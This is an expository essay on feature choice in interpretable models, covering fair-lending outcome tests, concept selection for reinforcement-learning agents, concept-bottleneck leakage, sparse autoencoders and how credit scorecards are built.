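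### Objections to relying on outcomes

A rejected borrower wants to know why she was rejected, and a statistic about her group doesn't explain that. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A model can also pass a group test while misjudging individuals. For example, the model that only counted late payments overestimated Ana's risk. If borrowers like her are equally common in every group, comparing the groups' average prices won't reveal the error.

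Gillis accepts that leaving out a protected attribute may count as a fair procedure, whatever its effect on gaps between groups. But she argues that formally excluding an attribute doesn't stop it from influencing the decision. This is a good reply to Goldman Sachs, but it doesn't help Ana, who needs someone to examine the features. A regulator can test outcomes and also require reasons.

Outcome tests also need data on protected attributes. Mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race, but for most other consumer loans, lenders generally may not ask about it. Gillis's proposal partly solves this, because the regulator could hold the data without the lender seeing them. But the regulator's dataset would need every feature that the lender's model uses. If a model priced loans from shopping records, the regulator would need the shopping records of people whose race it knows. Those records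 would be hard to assemble, and many people would not want a government to have them.

The hardest problem is deciding which disparity counts. In the admissions example, using the scores and ignoring group treats people with the same score alike, so a regulator who includes the score in S will find no gap, while one who counts places will find 64 for group A and 36 for group D. Amsterdam faced a similar choice with its welfare-fraud model.

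Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that regulators have paid too much attention to equal outcomes, such as equal approval rates, and too little to equal validity, meaning equal accuracy in identifying who will repay. Credit scores predict default less well for minority applicants, partly because their credit files contain less information. A lender could equalise approval rates by approving minority applicants at random, but it would then lend to people who will default and turn away people who would have repaid. Better data about a group can also make predictions more accurate while widening the gap in approvals. Caro and colleagues propose balancing the two aims and letting regulators choose the weights. That seems sensible, but the choice of weights is political, and regulators can't settle it with a test.

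### The legal standing of outcome tests in late 2026

An outcome test has little force unless the law attaches consequences to unequal outcomes. For most consumer credit, the main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB implements through Regulation B. The regulation had referred to an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the agency's new rule.

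The CFPB published that rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. It removes the effects test and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The CFPB argued that the Act lacks the language about effects that other statutes contain, and that the old regulation relied only on legislative history. The ban on disparate treatment remains. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

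Mortgages are a partial exception because the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a precedent that the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine discusses in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. If the courts accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a credit-card company can't face such a claim under that Act, but a mortgage lender like the one in Gillis's simulation still can under the Fair Housing Act.

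It is uncertain whether they will. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to the Law360 headline *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

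Some states have moved the other way. California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen the state's fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to overturn them, arguing that the state is forcing lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument has some merit. In Gillis's college example, the gap narrowed because the model used race, and she doubts that a lender could lawfully do the same. But lenders can also try other features, such as rent payments, and compare the results.

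For credit that only the federal Act covers, the new rule brings back the approach that Gillis criticises. *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026), in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports that the rule moves lenders' legal risk from statistical outcomes to how they make and document decisions. A bank now has a strong defence if it can show that its model never received a customer's gender, unless someone can prove that the bank chose the other features in order to discriminate.

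## The view that an algorithm should choose the features

Gillis would let lenders choose their own features and then test the prices. Raman and colleagues would hand much of the choice to an algorithm. They work on software agents that make a series of decisions, such as programs that play video games or dose insulin. To make such an agent readable, a developer usually picks some features, trains an agent that uses only those, checks how well it does and tries again with a different set. This is slow, and the developer never finds out whether a better set exists. One of their games has 44 candidate features, and there are about 7.7 billion ways to choose 11 of them.

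Their features are concepts with yes/no values, such as whether a paddle is above the middle of the screen. A separate model often has to predict these values from raw data such as the screen's pixels.

### States, actions and long-run value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total under any policy is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

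The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy from then on. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q.

Raman and colleagues give an example with four states in a ring, so that state 1 lies between states 4 and 2. The agent can move left, move right or stay. States 1 and 3 pay a reward of 1 at every step, and states 2 and 4 pay nothing. With a discount of 0.9, staying in state 1 forever is worth 10. An agent in state 2 gets nothing now but can reach a paying state in one step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action values are:

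| State | Stay | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |

The best policy stays in states 1 and 3 and leaves states 2 and 4. Averaged over the four starting points, it earns 9.5.

Choosing features is harder for a sequence of decisions than for a single prediction, because a feature may matter only for what happens several steps later. In a game where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the door's location is useful only if the agent can get the key first.

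### When two states can share a description

A state abstraction is a feature map φ for an agent. It maps each state s to a description φ(s), and the agent acts on the description alone. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. The agent's position has two coordinates, but only the distance along the hallway matters, so φ can drop the other coordinate without hurting the agent's performance.

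In most problems it is less obvious which states can safely share a description. Li, Walsh and Littman compared five rules in 2006, which Abel sets out. From strictest to loosest, they allow φ to merge two states if the states have

- the same reward for every action and the same chances of leading to each group of states
- the same action values under every policy
- the same action values under the best policy
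- the same best action, with the same value
- the same best action.

Any grouping of states that one rule allows, the looser rules allow too. The agent can still learn the best policy under the first four rules, but it may not under the loosest. The best policy still exists under that rule, since all the states in a group need the same action, but the agent learns from rewards averaged over each group, and those averages can make a worse policy look better.

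Raman and colleagues use the loosest rule to guide their algorithm, but their performance guarantee relies on action values.

Two states rarely have exactly equal action values, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow merged states to differ a little. Let ε be the largest difference in Q, for any action, between two states with the same description. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plans with the merged states loses at most

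2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, whichever state it starts from.

In the proof, merging states makes the agent's estimates of action values wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), because an error of ε can recur at every time step. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but it may have overestimated that action and underestimated the best one, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent can make such a choice at every time step, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

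Suppose the agent in the ring can have only one concept. If the concept is whether the state's number is even, states 1 and 3 share a description, and so do 2 and 4. The rows in the table are identical within each pair, so ε = 0, the bound is 0 and the agent earns the full 9.5.

If the concept is whether the number is divisible by 3, then states 1, 2 and 4 look the same to the agent, so it must act the same way in all three. Its best option is to keep moving in one direction, say right, until it reaches state 3, and stay there. This is worth 9 from state 2, 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 from state 1, and 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 from state 4. State 3 is worth 10, so the average is about 9.07. The agent leaves state 1, even though it gives a reward, because it can't tell it from state 2.

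The bound is useless for this concept. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so ε = 1.9 and the bound is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380. The agent loses at most 0.9, and no policy in this problem can earn more than 10. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is meaningless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), so it is informative only if ε is less than (1 − γ)/2. With a discount of 0.9, the values of merged states would have to agree to within 0.05 on a scale that runs to 10, and with a discount of 0.99, to within 0.005 on a scale that runs to 100.

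A smaller ε gives a smaller bound but doesn't prove that the agent will perform better. Raman and colleagues have to assume this improvement when they argue that well-chosen concepts also make human corrections more useful. The theory therefore gives a sensible reason to prefer some vocabularies to others, but rarely a usable guarantee of performance.

### How the algorithm picks concepts

Raman and colleagues call their algorithm Decision-Relevant Selection. It needs an opaque agent that has already learned the task from raw states, and a neural network that estimates action values. The algorithm records the states that this agent visits and computes, for each pair,

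D(s, s′) = the largest difference |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| over all actions a.

It then looks for a set of at most k concepts that minimizes the sum of D over all unseparated pairs. The concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs with different best actions, though the algorithm lowers this threshold if no set can meet it.

In the ring, the even-number concept does not separate state 1 from state 3 or state 2 from state 4. D is 0 for both pairs, so the sum is 0. The divisibility-by-3 concept does not separate 1 from 2 or 1 from 4, which each have D = 1.9, or 2 from 4, which has D = 0. Its sum is 3.8, and it separates only half the pairs of states with different best actions. The algorithm picks the even-number concept.

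Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice the search took under ten minutes, because agents encounter few of the possible combinations of concepts. Pong had 228 candidate concepts, but the agent encountered only 1,951 distinct combinations in 200,000 steps.

Raman and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the set of k concepts with the lowest ε, but the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. It applies only when the algorithm separates pairs strictly in order, largest D first, and doesn't use the 75% rule. In the experiments they kept the 75% rule and dropped the strict ordering, which had made the agent worse at one of the tasks. Without the ordering, the algorithm minimises a sum, whereas ε is a maximum, so it might leave one pair with a difference of 10 merged to separate twenty pairs with a difference of 1. Losing the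 guarantee matters little, since the bound is so often uninformative, but it means that the case for the algorithm rests on its experimental results.

Another version allows for mistakes in predicting the concepts. If each prediction is right with probability δ, and errors are independent, then two states that differ on a concept still look different with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², because their predictions differ only when both are right or both are wrong. That probability is 90.5% for a concept predicted with 95% accuracy, but 74.5% at 85% accuracy. A highly relevant concept may therefore be a poor choice if it is hard to predict.

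### What the algorithm achieved

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm on five tasks, letting it keep a quarter of the candidate concepts. They compared it with choosing concepts at random, choosing those whose answers varied most, and greedily choosing those that best accounted for differences in action values. The middle column below is for agents that received the true answer for each concept. The last column is for agents that used predicted answers, after a simulated user corrected a random half of the concepts. The researchers had deliberately undertrained these agents, except in CartPole.

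| Task | Gain over the best rival method | Gain after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid (fetching a key and opening a door) | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | none (it did poorly) | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Glucose (dosing insulin for a simulated patient) | 44% | not tested |

The algorithm did much better in Pong when the concepts had to be predicted. The largest percentages are so large partly because the competing methods did poorly. A good choice of concepts wasn't always enough. In CartPole, no agent with only two concepts scored above 38 on a scale of 0 to 100. With three concepts and 95% accurate predictions, the score rose to 77.

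The selected concepts can themselves be informative. In MiniGrid, the algorithm made two choices that a developer might not have guessed. It kept three of the four concepts about which way the agent was facing, which the rival methods had left out, and it kept none about the horizontal position of the key or the door.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on a standard set of bird photographs, where the task is to name the species. The photographs are labelled with 312 concepts, such as wing colour, and most earlier work uses 112 that people selected. The algorithm chose the same 112 when set to pick that many. When it picked 80, accuracy was within 0.6% of that achieved with the hand-picked set. This is good evidence that software can replace manual selection in this case. It is weak evidence for decision relevance, because ranking the concepts by how much they varied produced the same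 112.

Calling these agents interpretable is also questionable, because a person can see which concepts go into the neural network but not how it combines them to choose actions. The network is small, with two layers of 64 units in CartPole and up to 512 units in a layer in Boxing.

### The agent that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents with readable rules as well as readable features. Their software lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. Hand-written functions then compute relations between objects, such as distance and speed. The researchers train a small neural network to play from these features, which they then convert into a decision tree. Across nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as, or better than, ordinary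 deep-learning agents that learn from pixels.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When the researchers read the tree for one of their Pong agents, they found that the agent largely ignored the ball and chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's.

This strategy worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

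Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. Their own agent and the ordinary deep-learning agents both dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which show which parts of an image matter most to a network but not how it uses them, hadn't revealed the problem. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

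The decision tree revealed only what the readable agent was doing. The researchers found the flaw in the deep-learning agents by making the opponent invisible, a test anyone could have run without naming a single feature. But people had studied Pong agents for years without finding this flaw, and the researchers knew what to hide because of the tree. They also had to know enough about Pong to see that watching the opponent was a mistake, much as the pneumonia researchers had to know that asthma is dangerous.

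The repair was simple. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. On the original game, where scores run from −21 to 21, it averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agent that had every feature. (They removed some irrelevant features, such as colours, at the same time.)

The researchers could also leave the opponent in and change the reward. When they gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, it stopped relying on the opponent. But such rewards can have unintended effects. In a skiing game, an agent rewarded for being close to the flags learned to stop between them, and the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

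Suppose the developers had left the opponent out of the vocabulary from the start, perhaps because a player only needs to hit the ball. They would have had a good agent and a sensible decision tree, but no reason to suspect that other agents, which learn from pixels that always include the opponent, were following the opponent. The omission would have removed the fault from their own agent, because the ball's position is available and is all the agent needs. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, leaving out asthma would have kept the misleading risk estimates and hidden their cause.

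An algorithm that selects for decision relevance probably wouldn't have caught the mistake. Raman and colleagues' candidate concepts for Pong include the opponent's position. If the opponent's paddle and the ball are nearly always at the same height, concepts about either one separate nearly the same pairs of states, which gives little basis for selecting the ball. The algorithm also measures relevance in games where the opponent is visible, and the difference between the two shows only in situations that the agent hasn't met.

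### People still write the list of candidates

Raman and colleagues' algorithm selects from a list that someone has to write. In CartPole, the raw state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers turned these into 12 yes/no concepts by choosing two thresholds each for position and angle and four each for the two velocities. For insulin dosing, they set the thresholds by hand to suit each quantity, with finer steps near zero for some. A credit analyst makes the same decisions when binning age or income.

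The algorithm first merges any states that have the same answers to every candidate concept, so the differences between them never enter the sum it minimises. A sum near zero could therefore mean that the chosen concepts capture everything important, or that the list of candidates was too coarse. In the credit example, the algorithm might choose "months since last late payment" because Ana and Ben call for different decisions, but only if someone had put it on the list. A developer can check for this problem by training an agent on all the candidates and comparing it with the opaque agent. If the new agent does much worse, the list is probably missing something.

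The developer also chooses what kinds of features can be on the list. Delfosse and colleagues describe a game by its objects and the relations between them. This suits Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man the agent has to find its way through a maze, and they note that their features don't yet cover mazes. When they removed the relations and kept only the objects' properties, the decision trees got worse at six of the nine games. Neural networks with the same inputs got noticeably worse at only one, because a network, unlike a small tree, can compute a distance from two positions. Simpler models therefore depend more on what people compute for them in advance.

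Several methods for classifying images already use a language model to write the list of features. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) observes that the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in their developers' own tests, which suggests that the lists lack information that the images contain. The approach also requires concepts that someone can put into words and a language model that understands them, which is demanding in a specialised field. A language model can make the list longer and save people work, but the list then depends on assumptions built into the model instead of a person's assumptions.

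### Concepts that carry more than their names

A different approach is to let a network learn the features while people supply the names. The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, such as "black wings", from an image. The second part, called the head, predicts the label, such as the species, from those concepts. A user can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the label changes.

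This works only if the predicted concept contains only the information its name suggests, and often it contains more. Suppose the network gives "black wings" a probability of 0.97 for crows and 0.91 for blackbirds. Anyone checking the concept would read both numbers as "yes" and mark them correct. But the head can learn that 0.97 means crow. The concept then carries information about the species that is unrelated to wing colour, which researchers call information leakage.

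Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing the predicted concept ĉ with its true value c. For a label y, their score is

[I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y), or zero if this is negative.

Here I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. A positive score means the predicted concept contains more information about the label than the true concept could. A similar score measures the information the predicted concepts contain about each other.

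Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models that scored almost the same on both concepts and labels but leaked by different amounts. In one pair, which classified artificial images of simple shapes, both models predicted every concept and every label with an accuracy of 1.000. They differed only in how strongly training had penalised errors in the concepts. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts. The other fell 67 percentage points short, because its head had learned to rely on leaked information that the true values don't contain.

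In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode clues about the spread in the number for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

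*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a different test based on the same idea. It starts with the concepts least related to the label and checks whether their predicted values identify the label better than their true values do, which would mean that the concepts leak.

Leakage also occurs when an algorithm discovers the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs trained on discovered concepts, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the label. Two designs that give each concept a richer representation scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that a model's decisions depend on its concepts.

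Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding each predicted concept to yes or no before it reaches the head. Raman and colleagues trained the parts one after the other but kept the unrounded predictions to preserve information. Their agents could therefore use information beyond what the concepts' names convey, at least in the experiments with predicted concepts.

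Rounding makes a model less accurate when the concepts don't cover everything relevant. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the chosen set of concepts fundamentally limits attempts to escape the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and defends some leakage, arguing that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and that a model restricted to them will be too inaccurate for anyone to want.

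The evidence comes from the bird photographs, with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified the right species 47.6% of the time. Another model, with 500 additional inputs that it could fill with anything useful from the image, was right 73.3% of the time. Both predicted the named concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained the second model with an extra penalty for getting the species wrong when it received the true concepts. As a result, its accuracy rose when a user corrected its concept values.

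The second model also seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way as the first. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but a less convincing defence of readability. The largest weights may belong to named concepts, but the 500 small weights on unnamed inputs can add up, and here they raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points. A reader who sees only the 22 concepts can't tell which predictions depended on the other inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the model without leakage explains no more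 and is wrong more often. A partial explanation may be enough for identifying birds, but in lending, some of the unnamed inputs could encode a borrower's race, and nobody could discover this by reading the named concepts.

### Features extracted from language models

With language models, researchers often reverse the order: an algorithm finds the features first, and people or other models name them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. At any moment, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The autoencoder approximates it as a sum

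h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed direction, which serves as a feature, and each a is how active that feature is. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and, in a common version, the sum of the activities. Most of the activities are therefore zero for any given text, and a person can look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

Nobody gives the autoencoder a list of candidate features, so this is the purest case of an algorithm choosing them. But the researcher still sets m, the number of features, and changing m can change which features are learned. Suppose "red" and "circle" are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the model's state for a red circle is their sum. With only these two features, the autoencoder needs an activity of 1 for each, so the penalty, which is proportional to total activity, is proportional to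 2. If there is room for a third feature pointing at "red circle", that feature alone can represent the state with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both options represent the state perfectly, so training favours the combined feature because its penalty is lower.

The feature "red" would then be inactive for red circles. Someone who checked that feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't registered the colour, even though the feature with that name would have been active in the smaller autoencoder. The example is artificial, but the same tendency exists whenever two ideas often occur together. Changing the size of the autoencoder can therefore change what a feature's name means, and no size is obviously correct.

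Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this research has the same goal as work on concept bottlenecks: to confine the information about each concept to a known part of the model. But researchers who study language models accept that other information will always be present, and try to locate each concept instead of removing everything else. They can check a feature's name by changing the feature's activity and seeing whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the name. Espinosa Zarlenga cites studies in which such changes were well targeted. This check provides better evidence than the name alone, but it tests only one feature at a time. The sum of the features also only approximates h, so the language model can still use information that no feature captures.

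## Which assumptions a credit scorecard builds into its features

A credit scorecard is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder, and people usually choose its features. Anyone can add up the points on the finished card, but the card doesn't show the decisions that produced them.

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, describe how lenders usually build credit scorecards. They then build two from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, one with bins and features chosen by hand and one with both chosen by an algorithm.

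### Defining default and choosing the variables

The developer first has to define a default. A common definition is a payment at least 90 days late within a fixed period, which is two years in Poretschkin and Naeven's dataset. Under this definition, someone who was 80 days late twice counts as a good payer, and so does someone who stopped paying in the third year. If the lender chose 60 days instead, people like the first would count as bad payers and the points would change, but the finished card doesn't show which definition the developer used.

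The lender also has to decide whose repayments to learn from, and it usually has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a lender whose earlier policy had accepted 69% of applicants. The default rate was 8.7% among all applicants and 3.3% among the accepted ones. The relationship between a feature and default also differed between the two groups, but only for features that the earlier policy had used. A scorecard built from accepted borrowers therefore depends partly on the lender's past decisions.

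Lenders often start with hundreds of variables. They drop some for technical or regulatory reasons before checking whether those variables predict default, then choose a shortlist partly by judgement. Poretschkin and Naeven removed age and number of dependents on ethical grounds. If a scorecard doesn't include age, a reader can't tell whether age failed to predict default or the developer decided not to use it.

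### Binning and manual correction

Next, the developer divides each remaining feature into bins. Poretschkin and Naeven's algorithm searches for the split that best separates defaulters from other borrowers. By common rules of thumb, every bin should hold at least 5% of borrowers and include some from both groups.

Developers also usually require risk to move in one direction across the bins. Poretschkin and Naeven decided beforehand that higher income should mean lower risk, and the algorithm rejected any split that broke this pattern. In the raw figures, borrowers who reported a monthly income of up to 2,692 defaulted slightly less often (8.8%) than those between 2,692 and 4,000 (9.1%). With about 14,000 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance, so it was reasonable to remove it. But a reader who sees the points rise steadily with income should know that the developer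 required this.

The researchers applied a stricter rule to the manual card, dropping any feature whose bins couldn't both satisfy the constraints and make intuitive sense. This makes a card easier to defend, but it also removes surprising patterns that might be warnings, such as the effect of asthma in the pneumonia data.

Missing values get their own bin, which doesn't have to follow the pattern of the other bins. About a fifth of the borrowers in the training data had no recorded income, and they defaulted less often than average (5.5% compared with 6.7%). The manual card therefore gives them 2 points, while a borrower who reports 4,500 a month loses 2. An applicant with that income would score 4 points higher by leaving the question blank. The card shows this oddity, but not why the incomes were missing.

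### How merging two bins turns a good sign into a bad one

The developer then gives each bin its weight of evidence, which is positive if the bin holds a larger share of the good payers than of the bad ones. Suppose a lender has 900 good payers and 100 bad ones, and sorts them by the age of their oldest credit card. (The numbers are invented.)

| Age of oldest card | Good payers | Bad payers | Default rate | Weight of evidence |
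|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 24 months | 200 | 60 | 23% | −0.99 |
| 24 to 119 months | 400 | 30 | 7% | +0.39 |
| 120 months or more | 300 | 10 | 3% | +1.20 |

The middle bin, for example, has 44.4% of the good payers and 30% of the bad ones, so its weight is ln(0.444/0.3) = 0.39. A weight of zero would mean that the bin's default rate equals the overall rate of 10%.

Information value measures how well the whole feature separates good payers from bad ones. It is the sum over all bins of

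(share of good payers − share of bad payers) × weight of evidence.

Here the three bins contribute 0.375, 0.057 and 0.281, which makes 0.71.

Suppose the developer merges the first two bins, perhaps because ten years seems a natural dividing line. The merged bin has 600 good payers and 90 bad ones, so its weight is ln(0.667/0.9) = −0.30. The information value falls to 0.35.

Merging the bins changes the weight for a borrower whose oldest card is 60 months old from +0.39 to −0.30. The card's age now counts against her instead of in her favour, though no borrower's record has changed. The weight changes sign because her original bin has a below-average default rate of 7%, while the merged bin's rate is 13%, which is above average.

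Merging the last two bins instead would have left the information value at 0.63 and given her +0.66. The developer might have decided against the first merger after seeing the information value fall to 0.35, but a finished card doesn't show the information value or the rejected bins. A reader of the two-bin card would conclude that a five-year-old credit card is a bad sign.

### Why information value can mislead

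Developers also use information value to decide which features to keep. For their manual scorecard, Poretschkin and Naeven kept features with a value of at least 0.02. Information value measures each feature separately, although features often overlap.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured the overlap in their simulation, where they could calculate the true probability of default. For each group of features, they compared the ordinary information value with how much the group added once the rest of the record was known.

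| Group of features | Information value alone | Information value given the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.51 | 0.80 |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | 1.43 | 0.32 |
| Instalment debt | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Age of the credit file | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Ranking the groups by the middle column would put instalment debt far ahead of file age, although file age adds more to a model that already has the other features. The result for file age is partly artificial, because the researchers had made young files *less* risky in the simulation among people who used much of their available credit. The overlap also appears in real records of home-equity credit lines, where the number and mix of a borrower's accounts had an estimated value of 0.24 alone but only 0.04 given the other features.

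### From weights of evidence to points

The developer usually combines the features with a logistic regression:

ln(odds of repaying) = α + β₁W₁ + … + βₚWₚ,

where W₁ is the weight of evidence of the borrower's bin for the first feature. To get convenient numbers, the developer also picks a scale. On Poretschkin and Naeven's cards, 20 extra points double the odds of repaying, so a bin earns

(20 / ln 2) × β × W, or about 28.9 × β × W.

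If card age is the only feature, β is exactly 1, and the three bins in the example get −29, +11 and +35 points. Merging the first two bins lowers the score of the borrower with the 60-month card from +11 to −9. This 20-point drop halves the model's estimate of her odds of repaying.

The regression can't correct this because it multiplies all of a feature's weights by the same β. It can shrink the −0.30, but it can't separate five-year-old cards from new ones.

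With several features, β is often well below 1 because the features share information. On the algorithmic card, the bin for two or more payments between 30 and 59 days late has a weight of −1.90. The card would deduct 55 points for this bin if β were 1, but it deducts only 28. The points for a feature therefore depend on what else is on the card, and a reader can't tell from the 28 points how strongly such payments predict default by themselves.

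Poretschkin and Naeven's algorithmic and manual cards were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.852 and 0.850. They had identical bins for counts of late payments, but a borrower using 11% of her available credit would get 23 points for it on one card and 16 on the other, which corresponds to a 27% difference in the odds of repaying. This difference is much smaller than in the invented example because both cards have fairly fine bins. Still, cards that are about equally accurate can give the same person different scores, so accuracy alone can't show which bins are right.

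How a developer chose the bins may also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but it covers only systems with the "capability to infer". Poretschkin and Naeven argue that the algorithmic card has this capability because the data determined its bins. The manual card may not, because people fixed its structure and the data only set the coefficients. The European Commission's guidelines on this are confusing and not binding. The Act could therefore apply to only one of the cards, and a reader might not be able to tell which one from the finished cards.

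### Which reason a rejected applicant hears

When an American lender rejects someone because of a score, the reasons it gives must relate to factors it scored. A natural method is to find the features on which the applicant lost the most points, but which features those are depends on whom the lender compares her with. The official interpretations of Regulation B describe several methods, including comparing her with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the passing score.

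Suppose an applicant has −29 points for a new credit card and −13 for a late payment. (The averages are invented.)

| Feature | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average just above the passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest card | −29 | 8 | −15 |
| Late payments | −13 | 5 | 6 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 37 points behind on card age and 18 on late payments, so the main reason is her new card. Compared with people who barely passed, she is 14 points behind on card age and 19 on late payments, so the main reason is the late payment.

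Sudjianto and Burakov tested how often this happens with a more complicated model, an ensemble of decision trees. They simulated five populations and set the model to reject the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each population, they compared each of 400 rejected applicants with 50 who had narrowly passed, and divided the difference in estimated risk among six groups of features, using the same rule from game theory as SHAP.

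Comparing rejected applicants with the most similar passing applicants, instead of randomly chosen ones, changed the main reason for rejection in 32% of cases. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula for risk changed it in only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the main reason far more than errors in the model did.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of her credit limit. The last three rows show, in log odds, how much each item raised her estimated risk above the comparison group's.

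| | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference in risk | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of their credit as she did, so her use of credit couldn't explain the difference. Everyone in the similar group had been late too, so late payments explained less of it. The researchers picked this case because the change was especially large.

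They also measured what each part of her record revealed about her without comparing her with people who had passed. Their conditional weight of evidence is

ln(odds of default given the whole record) − ln(odds of default given the record without this feature).

If the rest of a record implies a 10% chance of default and adding the feature raises it to 20%, the odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, and the conditional weight is the log of their ratio, ln 2.25 = 0.81. Positive weights mean higher risk, unlike on an ordinary scorecard. For this applicant, late payments had a conditional weight of 2.01 and revolving credit 1.05. Both were real signs of risk, so either would have been a true reason, but which one she would hear first depended on the lender's choice of comparison group.

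An ordinary weight of evidence can't provide this kind of individual assessment, because everyone in a bin gets the same number. Using 85% of a credit limit has the same weight for someone with a clean fifteen-year record as for someone with a two-year record and recent late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov say that their measure isn't a reason for rejection either, since a reason has to explain a difference in scores.

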